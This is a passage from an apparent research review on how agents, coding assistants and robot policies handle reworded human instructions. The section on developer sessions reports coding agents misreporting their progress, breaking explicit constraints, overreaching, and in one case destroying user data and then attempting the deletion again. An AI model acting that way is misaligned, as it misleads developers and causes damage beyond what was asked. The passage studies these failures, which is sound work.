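Descriptions carry a similar risk. Suppose a tourist's "blue" also covers green, and green mushrooms are tasty. Misreading an instruction to take a blue mushroom matters only in patches where that instruction applies, but misreading a warning that blue is worth −2 makes the tourist avoid green mushrooms in every patch from then on. The longer an agent acts alone, the more it gains from a description it understands and loses from one it has misread.

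## How do agents in simulated worlds and in software fare when people use their own words?

Sentences generated from templates give little evidence about how agents handle people's own wording. Some researchers have therefore tested simulated agents on instructions that people wrote, and others have studied records of developers working with coding agents.

### Words the agent had never met

Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017) reported an early measurement in *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated board held up to 20 blocks marked with logos or digits. The agent saw the board from above and had to slide one block in small steps to the place an instruction described. People had written the instructions in their own words, and their requests for one arrangement ranged from a 24-word sentence about rows and open spaces to "Toyota,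 right side of SRI".

The agent trained on about 12,000 of these instructions and learned words only from them, so it had no learned meaning for a word that first appeared in testing. Misra and colleagues measured how far the blocks ended up from their correct positions, in block widths. On instructions kept out of training, the mean error was 3.49 when the agent had met every word before, 3.97 when one word was new and 4.19 when two were. An agent that stopped immediately without moving any blocks had a mean error of 5.95 over the whole set.

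Unknown words increased the agent's error somewhat, but most of the error occurred even without them. The agent often came near the target but failed to stop there. Its final error averaged 3.60 across all instructions, while its closest approach averaged 2.72. New two-word and three-word phrases made of familiar words had no significant correlation with performance.

The figures compare different instructions, and people may use rarer words for more awkward arrangements, which would be harder whatever the wording. The averages also combine new words that hardly matter with new words that identify the block. The comparison covers only words that were new to the agent, because a word counted as known even if the agent had learned to use it differently from the writer.

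### From templates to people's own instructions

The agents in Hill, Mokrá and colleagues' *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020) faced a harder test because they trained only on template commands. They worked in a simulated room, which they saw in first person. In the finding task, the agent received a command such as "Find a pillow" and had to lift the correct one of two objects. In the putting task, it had to place one of three objects on a bed or a tray.

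For the tests, native English speakers supplied a synonym for each noun, so that "Find a pillow" became "Find a cushion". Other people explored a room containing one object and typed the object's name. For the putting task, people typed whole instructions, such as "place the mug in a container". The researchers asked them to vary their wording and not to mention colours. These instructions contained 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates.

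Some agents read their instructions through BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and words with similar uses tend to get similar numbers. An agent that has learned how to respond to "pillow" therefore has a fair chance of responding the same way to "cushion", even though it was never rewarded for doing so. Hill and colleagues kept BERT fixed during training so that it would not adapt to the templates.

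They also trained some agents with artificial typing errors, in which each character had a 1 per cent chance of changing to one on a neighbouring key. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Test instructions | Random choice | No pretraining | No pretraining, with typing errors | BERT, with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find: template | 50 | 91 | 86 | 89 |
| Find: synonym | 50 | 58 | 62 | 74 |
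| Find: people's own names for objects | 50 | 61 | 70 | 73 |
| Put: template | 17 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Put: synonym for the object | 17 | 48 | 61 | 88 |
| Put: synonym for the bed or tray | 17 | 9 | 27 | 79 |
| Put: synonyms for both | 17 | 3 | 17 | 70 |
| Put: people's own instructions | 17 | 36 | 45 | 70 |

When synonyms replaced both nouns, the success rate of the agent without pretraining fell from 99 to 3 per cent, worse than putting a random object in a random place. The BERT agent still succeeded 70 per cent of the time. A kind of pretraining that takes less compute, and gives each word the same numbers in every sentence, helped less. An agent with this pretraining succeeded 57 per cent of the time with a synonym for the object, but only 36 per cent with synonyms for both nouns.

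The benefit of BERT is less clear on the instructions that people typed. In the finding task, training with typing errors raised the score of the agent without pretraining from 61 to 70 per cent, close to the 73 per cent of the BERT agent in the table. A simpler BERT agent, trained without typing errors, did best with 76 per cent. In the putting task, an agent without pretraining that split words into smaller pieces and trained with typing errors reached 56 per cent, ahead of the simpler BERT agent's 49. So part of the agents' apparent trouble with people's vocabulary was trouble with their spelling. Spelling can't be the whole explanation, since training with typing errors also improved the scores on synonyms, which contained no typing errors. This training probably made the agents depend less on the exact letters.

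Some of the synonyms are questionable. The list gives "pencil" for a pen, "pen" for a pencil and "flower" for a switch. If a room held both a pen and a pencil, an agent told to lift the "pencil" when the target was the pen would lift the pencil and be marked wrong. Few rooms can have held both, so this pair hardly affects the averages. An agent asked for a "flower" is also marked wrong if it doesn't bring a switch, even though it hasn't misunderstood the word.

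Hill and colleagues also gave the typed instructions to five other people, who succeeded 75 per cent of the time in the finding task and 69 per cent in the putting task, about as often as the best agents. Some instructions were unclear, such as "Put a toy on the bed" in a room where any of the objects could be a toy. Some objects were hard to recognise, and one person had typed "cardboard" for a flag. Hill and colleagues conclude that their best agents were close to the highest score anyone could get. That is plausible, but the human figures come from only five people, and people and agents with the same average may fail on different instructions.

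### When only the layout of the prompt changes

Pretraining exposes large language models to nearly every common word before they are trained as agents. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) found in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* that reinforcement learning can still make the models depend on the form of the text used in that training. They used two text-only worlds. One is a version of BabyAI that describes the grid in sentences, such as "You see a purple box 2 steps left". The other, TWC, is a set of household tasks in which the agent has to put objects where they belong.

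At each step, the model received a prompt with the goal, the possible actions, a description of the scene and a list of what the agent was carrying. It chose an action based on the probability it assigned to the text of each one. Aissi and colleagues wrote the prompt in four formats, trained models on one of them and tested them on all four. The table shows the percentage success rates of the two largest models in the household tasks.

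| Prompt format | Llama 7B | Flan-T5 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled lines, as in training | 90 | 93 |
| Labelled lines in a different order | 72 | 89 |
| Tags around each part | 75 | 84 |
| Continuous prose | 79 | 74 |

Reordering the prompt's lines hurt Llama 7B more than rewriting the whole prompt as prose. The opposite was true for Flan-T5, so the formats have no general ranking. Changing the format also made a smaller Flan-T5 model less efficient when it succeeded. In one example, it alternated between two useless actions four times before proceeding with the task.

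The models' internal representations may explain why. Aissi and colleagues compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In the smallest model, after training on one format, the representations depended much more on the layout of the prompt than on what was happening in the kitchen. Two different situations in the same format had an average similarity of 0.99, while the same situation in two formats had a similarity of 0.38.

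Training on all four formats evened out the success rates but left the representations almost as far apart as before. Aissi and colleagues propose adding a penalty during training that pushes the model to represent the same situation alike in all four formats and to keep different situations apart. The model still earns rewards in only one format. They then tested the models on a fifth format that neither method had used.

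| Model | Trained on four formats | Trained on one format, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 77% | 92% |
| Flan-T5 780M | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 66% | 76% |

These results come from the household tasks. The penalty didn't always help in the grid world, where the 780M model averaged 82 per cent with it and 85 per cent with ordinary training on all four formats. Aissi and colleagues did not try the penalty on Llama 7B, which they found too expensive to train repeatedly. All five models are small and old by the standards of 2026.

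The experiment varied the format of the prompt far more than the meaning of its words. Every version of the example gave the goal as "clean the Kitchen" and called the mug a "clean mug". The prose version added some sentences about tidying up, but it didn't replace "mug" with "cup". In most products, people never see this part of the prompt, because software assembles it from their request and other information. A drop of this kind is therefore more likely after a software update than after a change in how somebody talks.

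### What developers object to

Developers judge a coding agent's work themselves, and their objections stay in the chat history. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Some of the agents worked in a code editor and others in a text terminal, where agents tend to take on larger jobs.

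GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, read each session and picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded claims that the quoted messages did not support, which reduced 29,896 episodes to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 per cent to be genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled what had gone wrong in each episode and why. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the experts' agreed labels 84 per cent of the time for what went wrong and 72 per cent of the time for the cause. The experts had initially agreed with each other on the cause in only 65 per cent of cases.

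Tang and colleagues distinguish between failing on an instruction, where an agent does not correctly do what the developer explicitly asked, and failing on an intention, where it does not work out what the developer meant beyond the literal words. One episode can involve both. The detailed label closest to the first is breaking an explicit constraint, which occurred in 38 per cent of episodes. The label closest to the second is misreading the developer's intent, which occurred in 27 per cent. Agents misreported their own progress in 23 per cent and wrote faulty code in 18 per cent. These percentages are shares of the recorded episodes, not of all requests.

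One developer asked an agent, "could we paginate?" The agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls and called this pagination. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. Tang and colleagues attribute the episode to an underspecified instruction, a cause they assign to 44 per cent of the misread intentions and 15 per cent of all episodes. It is also a vocabulary mismatch, because the agent applied "paginate" to endless scrolling while the developer apparently meant separate pages with a way to move between them. A few more words in the request would have prevented the misunderstanding under either explanation.

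In another session, a developer asked why one slide was "showing landscape". The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slides to 4:3, which it called "portrait". The developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape. Tang and colleagues label this as overreach and a misread intention. Both labels fit, but the agent also misused "portrait", since a 4:3 slide is wider than it is tall.

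Broken constraints are harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues attribute 74 per cent of them to a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received, a category they use when no more specific cause fits. In many examples, a difference in meaning is unlikely, such as when agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. The word "minimal" is more ambiguous. Some developers asked for minimal code and got extra checks on data that they had already validated, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the agent's default habits. The agent may have ignored the word, or it may have counted the checks as part of any minimal program, and the chat history would be the same in either case.

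Agents broke explicit constraints in 49 per cent of the terminal episodes and 32 per cent of the editor episodes, while underspecified instructions were more common in editors. The agents and the jobs also differed between terminals and editors, so the setting itself may not explain these differences. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, but the share of episodes that involved broken constraints grew.

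In about 90 per cent of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. Eleven caused damage that was hard to undo. In one, an agent's changes to a login system destroyed existing user data, and the agent then attempted another change that would have deleted the data again.

The method finds a problem only if the developer wrote about it in the chat. It probably undercounts small coding errors, because developers can fix them without comment. Differences in meaning are also easy to undercount, because a developer may not notice that the agent took a word differently. The result may look right until an unusual case comes up, as with the robot in a room without an orange ball. The sessions also come from developers who chose to make their logs public, and Tang and colleagues expect early adopters to be overrepresented among them.

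### Requests that rest on a false belief

Developers can also be wrong about what they need. In *BASIS* (2026), Ruan, Wang and colleagues had software experts read 100 longer sessions from one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used. The experts judged the developer's instruction complete and correct in 53 sessions, incomplete in 24, incorrect in 14 and both in 9. In the 47 sessions with a flawed instruction, the agent recognised the problem and acted on it 9 times, followed the instruction literally 22 times, and asked questions without noticing that the developer had misunderstood the situation 16 times.

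The 47 per cent figure is probably too high for coding sessions in general, because Ruan and colleagues sampled only sessions with more than eight turns, and a flawed request can make a session longer.

BASIS is a benchmark of 390 invented cases in which someone's request follows from a false belief. In one example, a program stops with an error about a missing module, and the user asks the agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it changes nothing. In another, a cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube and asks for help when this fails. One model suggested binding the mixture with egg yolk or cornflour, while another explained that the paste should not go into the pot.

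A language model wrote the false beliefs and requests, starting from existing datasets on programming, education, culture and personal preferences. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored each answer against a checklist. Ruan and colleagues compared plain requests for help with prompts that told the model to infer what the user believed and use that in its solution. They also supplied up to ten turns of earlier conversation. The table shows solution scores out of 100, averaged over the four subjects.

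| Model | Plain request | Told to infer the user's belief | Same prompt, with ten earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 62 |

Telling the models to infer beliefs helped all four on average, though Claude Sonnet 5 got worse on the preference cases. General advice to reason step by step did not have the same effect, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26 with it. Giving the models beliefs and background details from unrelated cases lowered average scores, which suggests that the content of the inference matters, not just the extra reasoning.

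Some of the improvement may come from the checklists, which require an answer to refute the user's misconception explicitly. A model that has just written down the misconception is more likely to do so. The judge was also one of the models being tested, although human experts agreed with 83 per cent of its solution scores in a sample.

The earlier turns raised scores more than the prompt did. This makes sense because a missing-module error often means that the package is missing, and the request alone may not show that this case is different. The low scores in the first two columns therefore partly reflect a lack of information. A coding agent at work could check which Python environment was active, but the models in this test had only the text they were given.

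### How much of the trouble is vocabulary?

The synonym tests by Hill and colleagues best isolate the effect of vocabulary, because they replace a noun without changing the task. Apart from the few doubtful synonyms, vocabulary mismatch explains almost all of the fall from 99 to 3 per cent. The instructions people typed also contain misspellings, unclear requests and wrong names for objects. The people who carried out these instructions faced the same faults, so comparing the agents' scores with theirs roughly allows for those faults. In the putting task, the agent without pretraining scored 33 points below them, mostly because of unfamiliar wording and spelling. The best BERT agent scored one point above them, so there is no sign that it had more trouble with vocabulary than another person would have had.

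In the block world, the error on instructions with one unknown word was 3.97, which is 0.48 higher than on fully familiar instructions. That difference, 12 per cent of the 3.97, is a reasonable estimate of the error due to missing words if the instructions were otherwise equally hard. Almost none of the fall that Aissi and colleagues measured comes from the kind of vocabulary mismatch in which a word has two meanings.

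The BASIS cases are designed around false beliefs. The user and the model agree about what "reinstall the package" means, and the request would fail even if a human colleague carried it out. The experts traced 25 of the 47 flawed coding sessions to the developer's limited view of the project and another 17 to the developer's preferences, experience or expertise. Some of those 17 may involve private meanings for words, but the label doesn't separate them.

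The large set of coding sessions does not reliably show what share of problems comes from vocabulary, because Tang and colleagues have no label for words that the developer and the agent understood differently. Such cases are spread across several other labels. Underspecified instructions, at 15 per cent, are the clearest measure of missing information, yet they include the pagination request. Misread intentions that did not result from underspecified instructions make up another 15 per cent or so, and may include differences in meaning as well as carelessness about context. A developer's later messages, such as corrections, sometimes show what the developer meant, but they seldom show whether the original wording would have misled a person too. Giving the same requests to a second developer would help to test this, much as Hill and colleagues gave their typed instructions to a second group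 of people.

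## How do robot policies fare when an instruction is reworded?

In simulated tests, vision-language-action models often handle synonyms no better than agents that learned their words from templates, even though their pretraining should help. Changing one word in an instruction can turn near-certain success into near-certain failure.

Most of these tests use LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks such as "put the moka pot on the stove", or SIMPLER, which simulates set-ups used to test real robots. At the start of each attempt, the simulator places the objects in one of a fixed set of layouts. The policy repeatedly receives camera images, the arm's position and a text instruction, and outputs the next few movements. A program checks whether the objects are where the task requires. In LIBERO, the attempt succeeds if they are there at any step before a time limit, while SIMPLER checks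 at a set moment. To test a rewording, researchers change the text but keep the layouts, the check and the required movements the same, so a reliable difference in success must come from the wording.

### Ten tasks, 4,092 rewordings

In a standard LIBERO test, the policy receives the same sentence it saw in training, which researchers call the canonical instruction. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces these sentences with paraphrases, which are intended to ask for the same task in different words. It uses the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, which all begin with the same objects in the same places, so a policy can identify the task only from the instruction. The policies' last round of training, called fine-tuning, used demonstrations from this environment with only the canonical instructions.

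Of the 4,092 paraphrases, 870 change only how the instruction expresses the action, as in "Fire up the stove" or "Could you turn on the stove?" Another 259 change only how it names the object, as in "Turn on the cooktop", and 2,963 change both. The table gives success rates in per cent and PRIDE, a score that gives more weight to paraphrases further from the original instruction.

| Model | Canonical instructions | Paraphrases | PRIDE |
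|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on these ten tasks | 97.9 | 64.7 | 58.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on a wider mix | 96.1 | 63.7 | 56.3 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 52.7 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 36.1 |
| π0.5, only the action part fine-tuned | 78.6 | 39.1 | 32.0 |

The five models that started at 97 to 99 per cent fell to between 46 and 76 per cent. The version of π0.5 in the last row, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, kept its pretrained part unchanged and lost more than the fully fine-tuned version. This suggests that the drop is not only due to fine-tuning overwriting what the pretrained model knew about language.

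PRIDE measures the distance between an instruction and its paraphrase in two ways. Keyword similarity, K, takes each content word of the original, finds the most similar word in the paraphrase and averages these similarities. Structural similarity, T, compares the grammatical trees of the two sentences and is lower when more edits are needed to turn one tree into the other. With equal weights, the distance is

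d = 1 − (K + T)/2

A policy earns d points for succeeding on a paraphrase at distance d and none for failing. Its PRIDE score is the points it earns as a percentage of the total distance of all the paraphrases. Suppose a policy faces two paraphrases, at distances of 0.1 and 0.3, and succeeds only on the nearer one. Its success rate is 50 per cent, but its PRIDE score is 25. VLA-Adapter's drop from 46 to 36 therefore means that its successes were mostly on the milder paraphrases.

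People may also disagree about whether a distant paraphrase makes the same request as the original. The benchmark includes hints such as "Is the stove heating up?", and a person could reasonably answer that question and leave the stove alone. Failures on such sentences reflect their indirectness as well as their vocabulary.

The effect of object names is the clearest sign of a vocabulary problem. Kim and colleagues found that replacing the object's name lowered success far more than changing the type of action phrase, and that success was lowest when an instruction combined a new name with an indirect request. They also report that in 80 to 96 per cent of failures the arm took a different path from the start, rather than carrying out the right one badly. Both findings suggest that the policies usually failed to identify the task. However, 72 per cent of the paraphrases change both the action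 and the object, so the headline success rates reflect heavier rewording than a single synonym.

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly released models on the same paraphrases, three times each. The models' average scores on standard LIBERO tasks were all between 96.5 and 98.1 per cent, but their scores on the paraphrases ranged from 51 per cent for FastWAM, which learns partly by predicting video, to 82 per cent for UnifoLM-VLA-0. Wang and colleagues judged that only three of the six evaluations followed the official procedure closely enough for strict comparison, but the range among those three was still 23 points. Their results for π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 were within half a point of the original ones, so the benchmark appears to give repeatable scores.

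A model's measured robustness to rewording can depend on the test. The same six models also took the language test in LIBERO-Plus, a separate benchmark with its own rewordings, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.60. Cosmos Policy came second on LIBERO-Plus and fifth on LIBERO-Para. Even among the three models with the best-documented runs, π0.5 beat GR00T-N1.7 on one test (86 to 84 per cent) and lost on the other (71 to 74). Six models are too few for a precise correlation, but a buyer choosing among them could have picked a different one depending on the test.

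### The stove and the hot plate

Replacing a single word in an instruction can greatly change how often a robot policy succeeds, which averages over thousands of paraphrases don't show. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, looked for pairs of instructions that differ by one edit and produce very different results. In one LIBERO task, π0.5 succeeded 100 per cent of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2 per cent of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate".

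Watts and Cui studied two policies. π0.5 had been fine-tuned on some of the LIBERO tasks. The older π0 worked on SIMPLER's tabletop tasks, and its fine-tuning had included rephrased instructions to make it less sensitive to wording. For each task, a language model reviewed how well many rephrasings had done and proposed sets of phrases to compare. Watts and Cui then ran each phrase 72 times with π0 (three times on each of 24 layouts) or 50 times with π0.5 (once on each of 50 layouts). They kept the sets in which the best and worst phrases differed significantly at the 5 per cent level and, for π0.5, by at least 18 points.

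They did not correct for making many comparisons. With 426 candidate pairs for π0.5, about 21 would pass a 5 per cent test by luck. The hot plate result, 50 successes against one, would remain significant after any correction, but the smaller differences need more caution. They also removed eight of the 23 significant sets for π0.5 because the losing phrase could have fitted more than one object in the scene. For example, "bottle" is ambiguous if there are two bottles, even if the robot understands the word.

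Some of the remaining swings look like ordinary gaps in vocabulary. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0's score by 19 points and π0.5's by 56. Broad words such as "can", "drink" and "thing" did worse than the object's everyday name, even when that name was missing from the training data. For example, lower-case "pepsi" scored 39 points higher than "soda".

Other effects are hard to explain by differences in meaning. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's success by 44 points, although a person would fetch the same can either way. π0 succeeded 69 per cent of the time when told that the "purple eggplant goes on the sponge", but only 8 per cent when "purple" was dropped. On another task, adding "purple" lowered success by 30 points. Plainer wording isn't always safer either. In one LIBERO comparison, "fire up the stove" succeeded every time and "turn on the stove" only 6 per cent of the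 time. In these cases, the policies' grounding A changes sharply between strings for which a person's H stays constant.

The swings were concentrated in tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning set. Among candidate pairs for those tasks, 44 per cent showed a significant swing of at least 18 points, compared with 5 per cent for other tasks, which is about what chance would produce. The 44 per cent figure isn't an estimate for random rewordings, because the language model had picked pairs that looked promising.

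Deliberately convoluted phrasing showed the same pattern. It cut π0.5's success from 97 to 47 per cent on tasks in the fine-tuning set and from 52 to 48 per cent on the others. The second drop is too small to distinguish from chance. Watts and Cui infer that the policy attends to language mainly where training taught it to. If so, steady success on the other tasks would suggest that the policy ignores the words, as some earlier studies of LIBERO had concluded.

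### The best available phrase

Watts and Cui also measured how much success better wording could recover. A vision-language model wrote 16 rephrasings of a task, the researchers scored each one in the simulator, and the model saw the scores before writing the next 16. After three rounds, they measured the best phrase again. The improvement was the same on layouts that had played no part in choosing the phrase, so it was not just luck.

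For π0, this search covered 12 tasks. Five used only object names from the robot's training instructions, and seven included at least one new noun. π0 did 21 points worse on the tasks with new nouns when given canonical instructions, but the gap shrank to 3 points with the best phrase for each task.

This result separates vocabulary from physical skill better than a drop in success does, because rewording would not have helped if the arm had been unable to handle the unfamiliar objects. Most of the apparent failure to generalise to new objects was a failure to respond to their names. But the search needs dozens of scored phrases for every task, while a person instructing a robot gives only one. The improvement is therefore the most that rewording could recover in this search, not an estimate of what a sensible user would gain by trying again.

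π0.5 had less to gain. The best phrases raised its success from 97 to 99 per cent on tasks in its fine-tuning set and from 52 to 66 per cent on others, so wording mattered there too, even though single edits seldom made a clear difference.

### Rewriting the request

If a policy reacts to wording in regular ways, software can rephrase a request before the policy receives it. Watts and Cui collected 5,453 scores, each for a task paired with a phrase. For tasks they could simulate, the score was the success rate. For the many they could not, they compared the policy's predicted gripper movements with those in a human demonstration. This measure is rougher, and its correlation with real success was 0.54. A language model then turned the scores into 10 to 20 written rules, such as keeping "plate" rather than "dish" or replacing "onto" with "on". Another model rewrites each new instruction once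 under these rules, and the policy itself stays unchanged.

The researchers tested the rules with π0 on the same 12 tasks, none of which had contributed evidence. Some test phrases came from the researchers' acquaintances, aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot to do it. The ranges below cover three models that applied the rules.

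| Source of the wording | Success without rewriting | Relative gain from rewriting with rules | Relative gain over rewriting without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoluted phrases from a model | 24.5% | 24–27% | 23–29% |
| People | 23.0% | 20–25% | 6–11% |
| Natural phrases from a model | 26.0% | 16–21% | 5–7% |

The relative gain of 16 to 27 per cent is small in absolute terms. For people's own phrases, successes rose from 23 in 100 attempts to 28 or 29. The canonical instructions succeeded 36 per cent of the time, so the rules recovered less than half of what people lost by using their own words. That comparison is rough because each task had only one canonical phrase. The last column shows that a good part of the benefit on ordinary requests came from having a language model tidy the sentence, with or without the rules. The rules themselves helped most with convoluted phrases.

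Rewriting can also lower success, which fell from 36 to about 31 per cent when the model rewrote canonical instructions without the special rules. The word "purple" helped on one task and hurt on another, so no fixed rule about colours can suit both.

In a repeat of the experiment with π0.5 on LIBERO, the method raised success on tasks in the fine-tuning set from 93.6 to 97.8 per cent and did not change success on other tasks. The gains came from specific word changes. Replacing "hot plate" or "burner" with "stove" raised success by 45 points on the few phrases that used those words, and replacing "dish" with "plate" raised it by 24. The method takes about 4 to 20 seconds before the robot moves, depending on the model, and nobody has tried it on a physical robot.

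### Is the meaning lost or left unused?

Rewriting an instruction works around the failure without explaining why it happened. A policy that fails on "hot plate" may not connect the phrase to the stove, or its language component may represent the right task while the component that produces movements fails to use that information. The robot fails either way, but the first problem calls for training the policy on more words and the second for repairing the link between words and movements.

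Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue for the second explanation. They worked mainly with VLA-Adapter, which conveniently has separate parts. A pretrained vision-language model, Qwen, turns the instruction and images into numbers called features, and a separate action module turns the features, the images and the arm's position into movements.

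The first test compared the movements that a policy predicted for a paraphrase with those it predicted for all ten canonical instructions in the same scene. In VLA-Adapter, the paraphrase's movements were closest to those for the correct instruction 67.5 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. The figure was 52 per cent for SmolVLA, a small model, and 94 per cent for π0.5. So the predictions still carried some information about the task after the instruction was reworded.

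Next they ran VLA-Adapter on a paraphrase but, just before the last block of the action module, replaced Qwen's features with those from the canonical instruction. Success rose from 60 to 96 per cent. This shows that the problem was in the paraphrase's features and that the arm could perform the task. The result alone can't show that those features preserved the paraphrase's meaning, since the replacement would raise success even if they had lost it entirely.

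Another experiment avoids this objection. Yin and Zhang used eight of the tasks to estimate 32 directions in which rewording tends to shift the features, then removed those components from the features of paraphrases for the two remaining tasks. They used nothing from those two tasks' canonical instructions, yet success rose from 55 to 90 per cent (from 11 to 18 of 20 episodes). The information about the task must therefore have been in the paraphrase's own features, mixed with a shift that the action module could not handle. The test was small, but removing 32 random directions did not bring the predicted movements closer to the canonical ones.

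Part of the shift came from the current camera image, which Qwen reads together with the instruction. Giving Qwen the same dummy image throughout raised success on LIBERO-Para from 47 to 62 per cent. The action module still received the real images by another route.

Their remedy, Grounded Semantic Re-binding, encodes the instruction with T5, a fixed, text-only language model. In VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA, the original language input always receives the neutral sentence "perform the task". The action module then trains from scratch on the usual demonstrations, with no paraphrases.

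| Model | Paraphrases, before and after | Canonical instructions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4.5% → 49.1% | 72% → 78% |
| VLA-Adapter | 46.8% → 70.9% | 98.2% → 98.0% |
| π0.5 | 73.6% → 75.6% | 93% → 91% |

Blanking out the old input was essential for VLA-Adapter. When Yin and Zhang added T5 but also left the instruction in its original place, success on paraphrases was 47.3 per cent, barely better than before. A test with conflicting instructions showed that the policy was still following the original input, the less reliable of the two. Success was 5 per cent when only T5 received the right task and 44 per cent when only the original input did.

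There is fairly good evidence that the instruction's meaning was present in VLA-Adapter but poorly used. The evidence is much weaker for the other policies. Swapping features at any single layer corrected at most 10 per cent of the error in predicted movements in SmolVLA and 31 per cent in π0.5, compared with 97 per cent in VLA-Adapter. Even the repaired VLA-Adapter lost 27 points when instructions were reworded.

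Yin and Zhang also built ParaVLA, a small policy that keeps language and vision separate until the action module. They describe its robustness to rewording as near-perfect because it succeeded 92 per cent of the time with canonical instructions and 91 per cent with paraphrases. They wrote the ten paraphrases themselves, such as "switch the stove on", and most keep the names of the objects. On LIBERO-Para, which often replaces those names, ParaVLA scored 72.5 per cent.

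### Policies that never see the words

*CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) takes the separation further by putting a small set of discrete codes between language and movement, and makes it possible to see where an error occurs. A text encoder turns the instruction into six codes for each step of the task. A planner uses the codes and the camera images to choose a sequence of basic motions, and a third component carries them out. Only the encoder receives the words, so two phrasings that produce the same codes are the same instruction to the rest of the robot.

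The policy succeeded 91.4 per cent of the time with canonical instructions and 81.1 per cent of the time with the paraphrases in LIBERO-Para. The encoder produced the right codes for 84.5 per cent of the paraphrases, and success on these was 91.0 per cent, almost the same as with canonical instructions. When it produced other codes, success fell to 27.2 per cent. The meaning is lost at the language stage here, because the policy is designed so that wording can have an effect only at that stage.

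A clear example of vocabulary mismatch came from replacing "cabinet" with "sideboard" in the instruction to put the bowl on top of the cabinet. The encoder gave 32 of 34 paraphrases with "sideboard" the codes for putting the bowl on the plate, and the robot then did that successfully. Across the benchmark, the encoder chose the codes for a different task in 181 episodes, and the robot carried out that task in 175 of them. Someone reading the codes could have spotted the error before the arm moved.

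The 81.1 per cent is not directly comparable with the scores of other policies. Arora and colleagues ran each paraphrase once, while the original LIBERO-Para results average five runs. They also trained the encoder on 27,222 paraphrases from a language model, after removing the few that exactly matched a test sentence, whereas Yin and Zhang's policies had trained only on canonical wording. The simulator set-up also affects scores. SmolVLA scored 83 per cent on canonical instructions in Arora and colleagues' tests and 92 per cent in Yin and Zhang's, from the same starting positions. Arora and colleagues call their result the highest reported on LIBERO-Para, but Wang and colleagues had recorded 82.2 per cent for UnifoLM-VLA-0 in an evaluation they marked as provisional.

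In a fairer comparison within the study, SmolVLA received extra training on the same paraphrases. On the same 200 episodes, it reached 36.5 per cent, up from 8, while CoBoVLA reached 78.5. The extra training also lowered SmolVLA's score on canonical instructions by 16 points. Training on more varied wording therefore helped less when language and movement shared a network, at least for this model and this amount of training.

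Two laboratories could report very different scores for the same policy without intending to test paraphrases, because versions of LIBERO differ in how they word some instructions. Some versions read the instruction from a different field of the task file, which has different wording for five of the ten tasks, such as "open the middle layer of the drawer". On those five tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 37 of 50 episodes with the standard wording and 11 of 50 with the other.

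LIBERO-Para also suits this design because it has only ten underlying tasks, so the encoder just has to sort sentences into a few known categories. Matching each paraphrase to the nearest canonical instruction might work nearly as well, but Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try this. A household robot would need codes for requests that nobody had listed in advance.

### What people leave out

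Benchmark paraphrases usually keep every detail of the original instruction. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) used a language model to reword instructions while keeping each object, attribute, spatial relation and goal, and a second model to check that these were preserved. One paraphrase uses "its new spot is on the plate" for where a black bowl should go. Few people talk like that, and people asking for help tend to leave out details that the listener can supply.

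Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, had 50 participants watch demonstrations of 15 tasks and write the instruction they would give another person for each, producing 750 instructions. Xu and Wu broke each task into events, such as placing one banana in a bowl, and each event into an action, an object and a destination, then checked which of these parts each instruction included.

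| Average per instruction | Tasks with one event | Tasks with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Share of parts mentioned in some form | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Share of parts named directly | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Separate steps expressed, per event | 1.00 | 0.21 |

As tasks grew, people wrote instructions like "put all the yellow objects in the left bin" instead of listing more steps, and relied on the listener to find the objects and move them one by one. Robot training data mostly contain short commands that name an action, an object and a destination.

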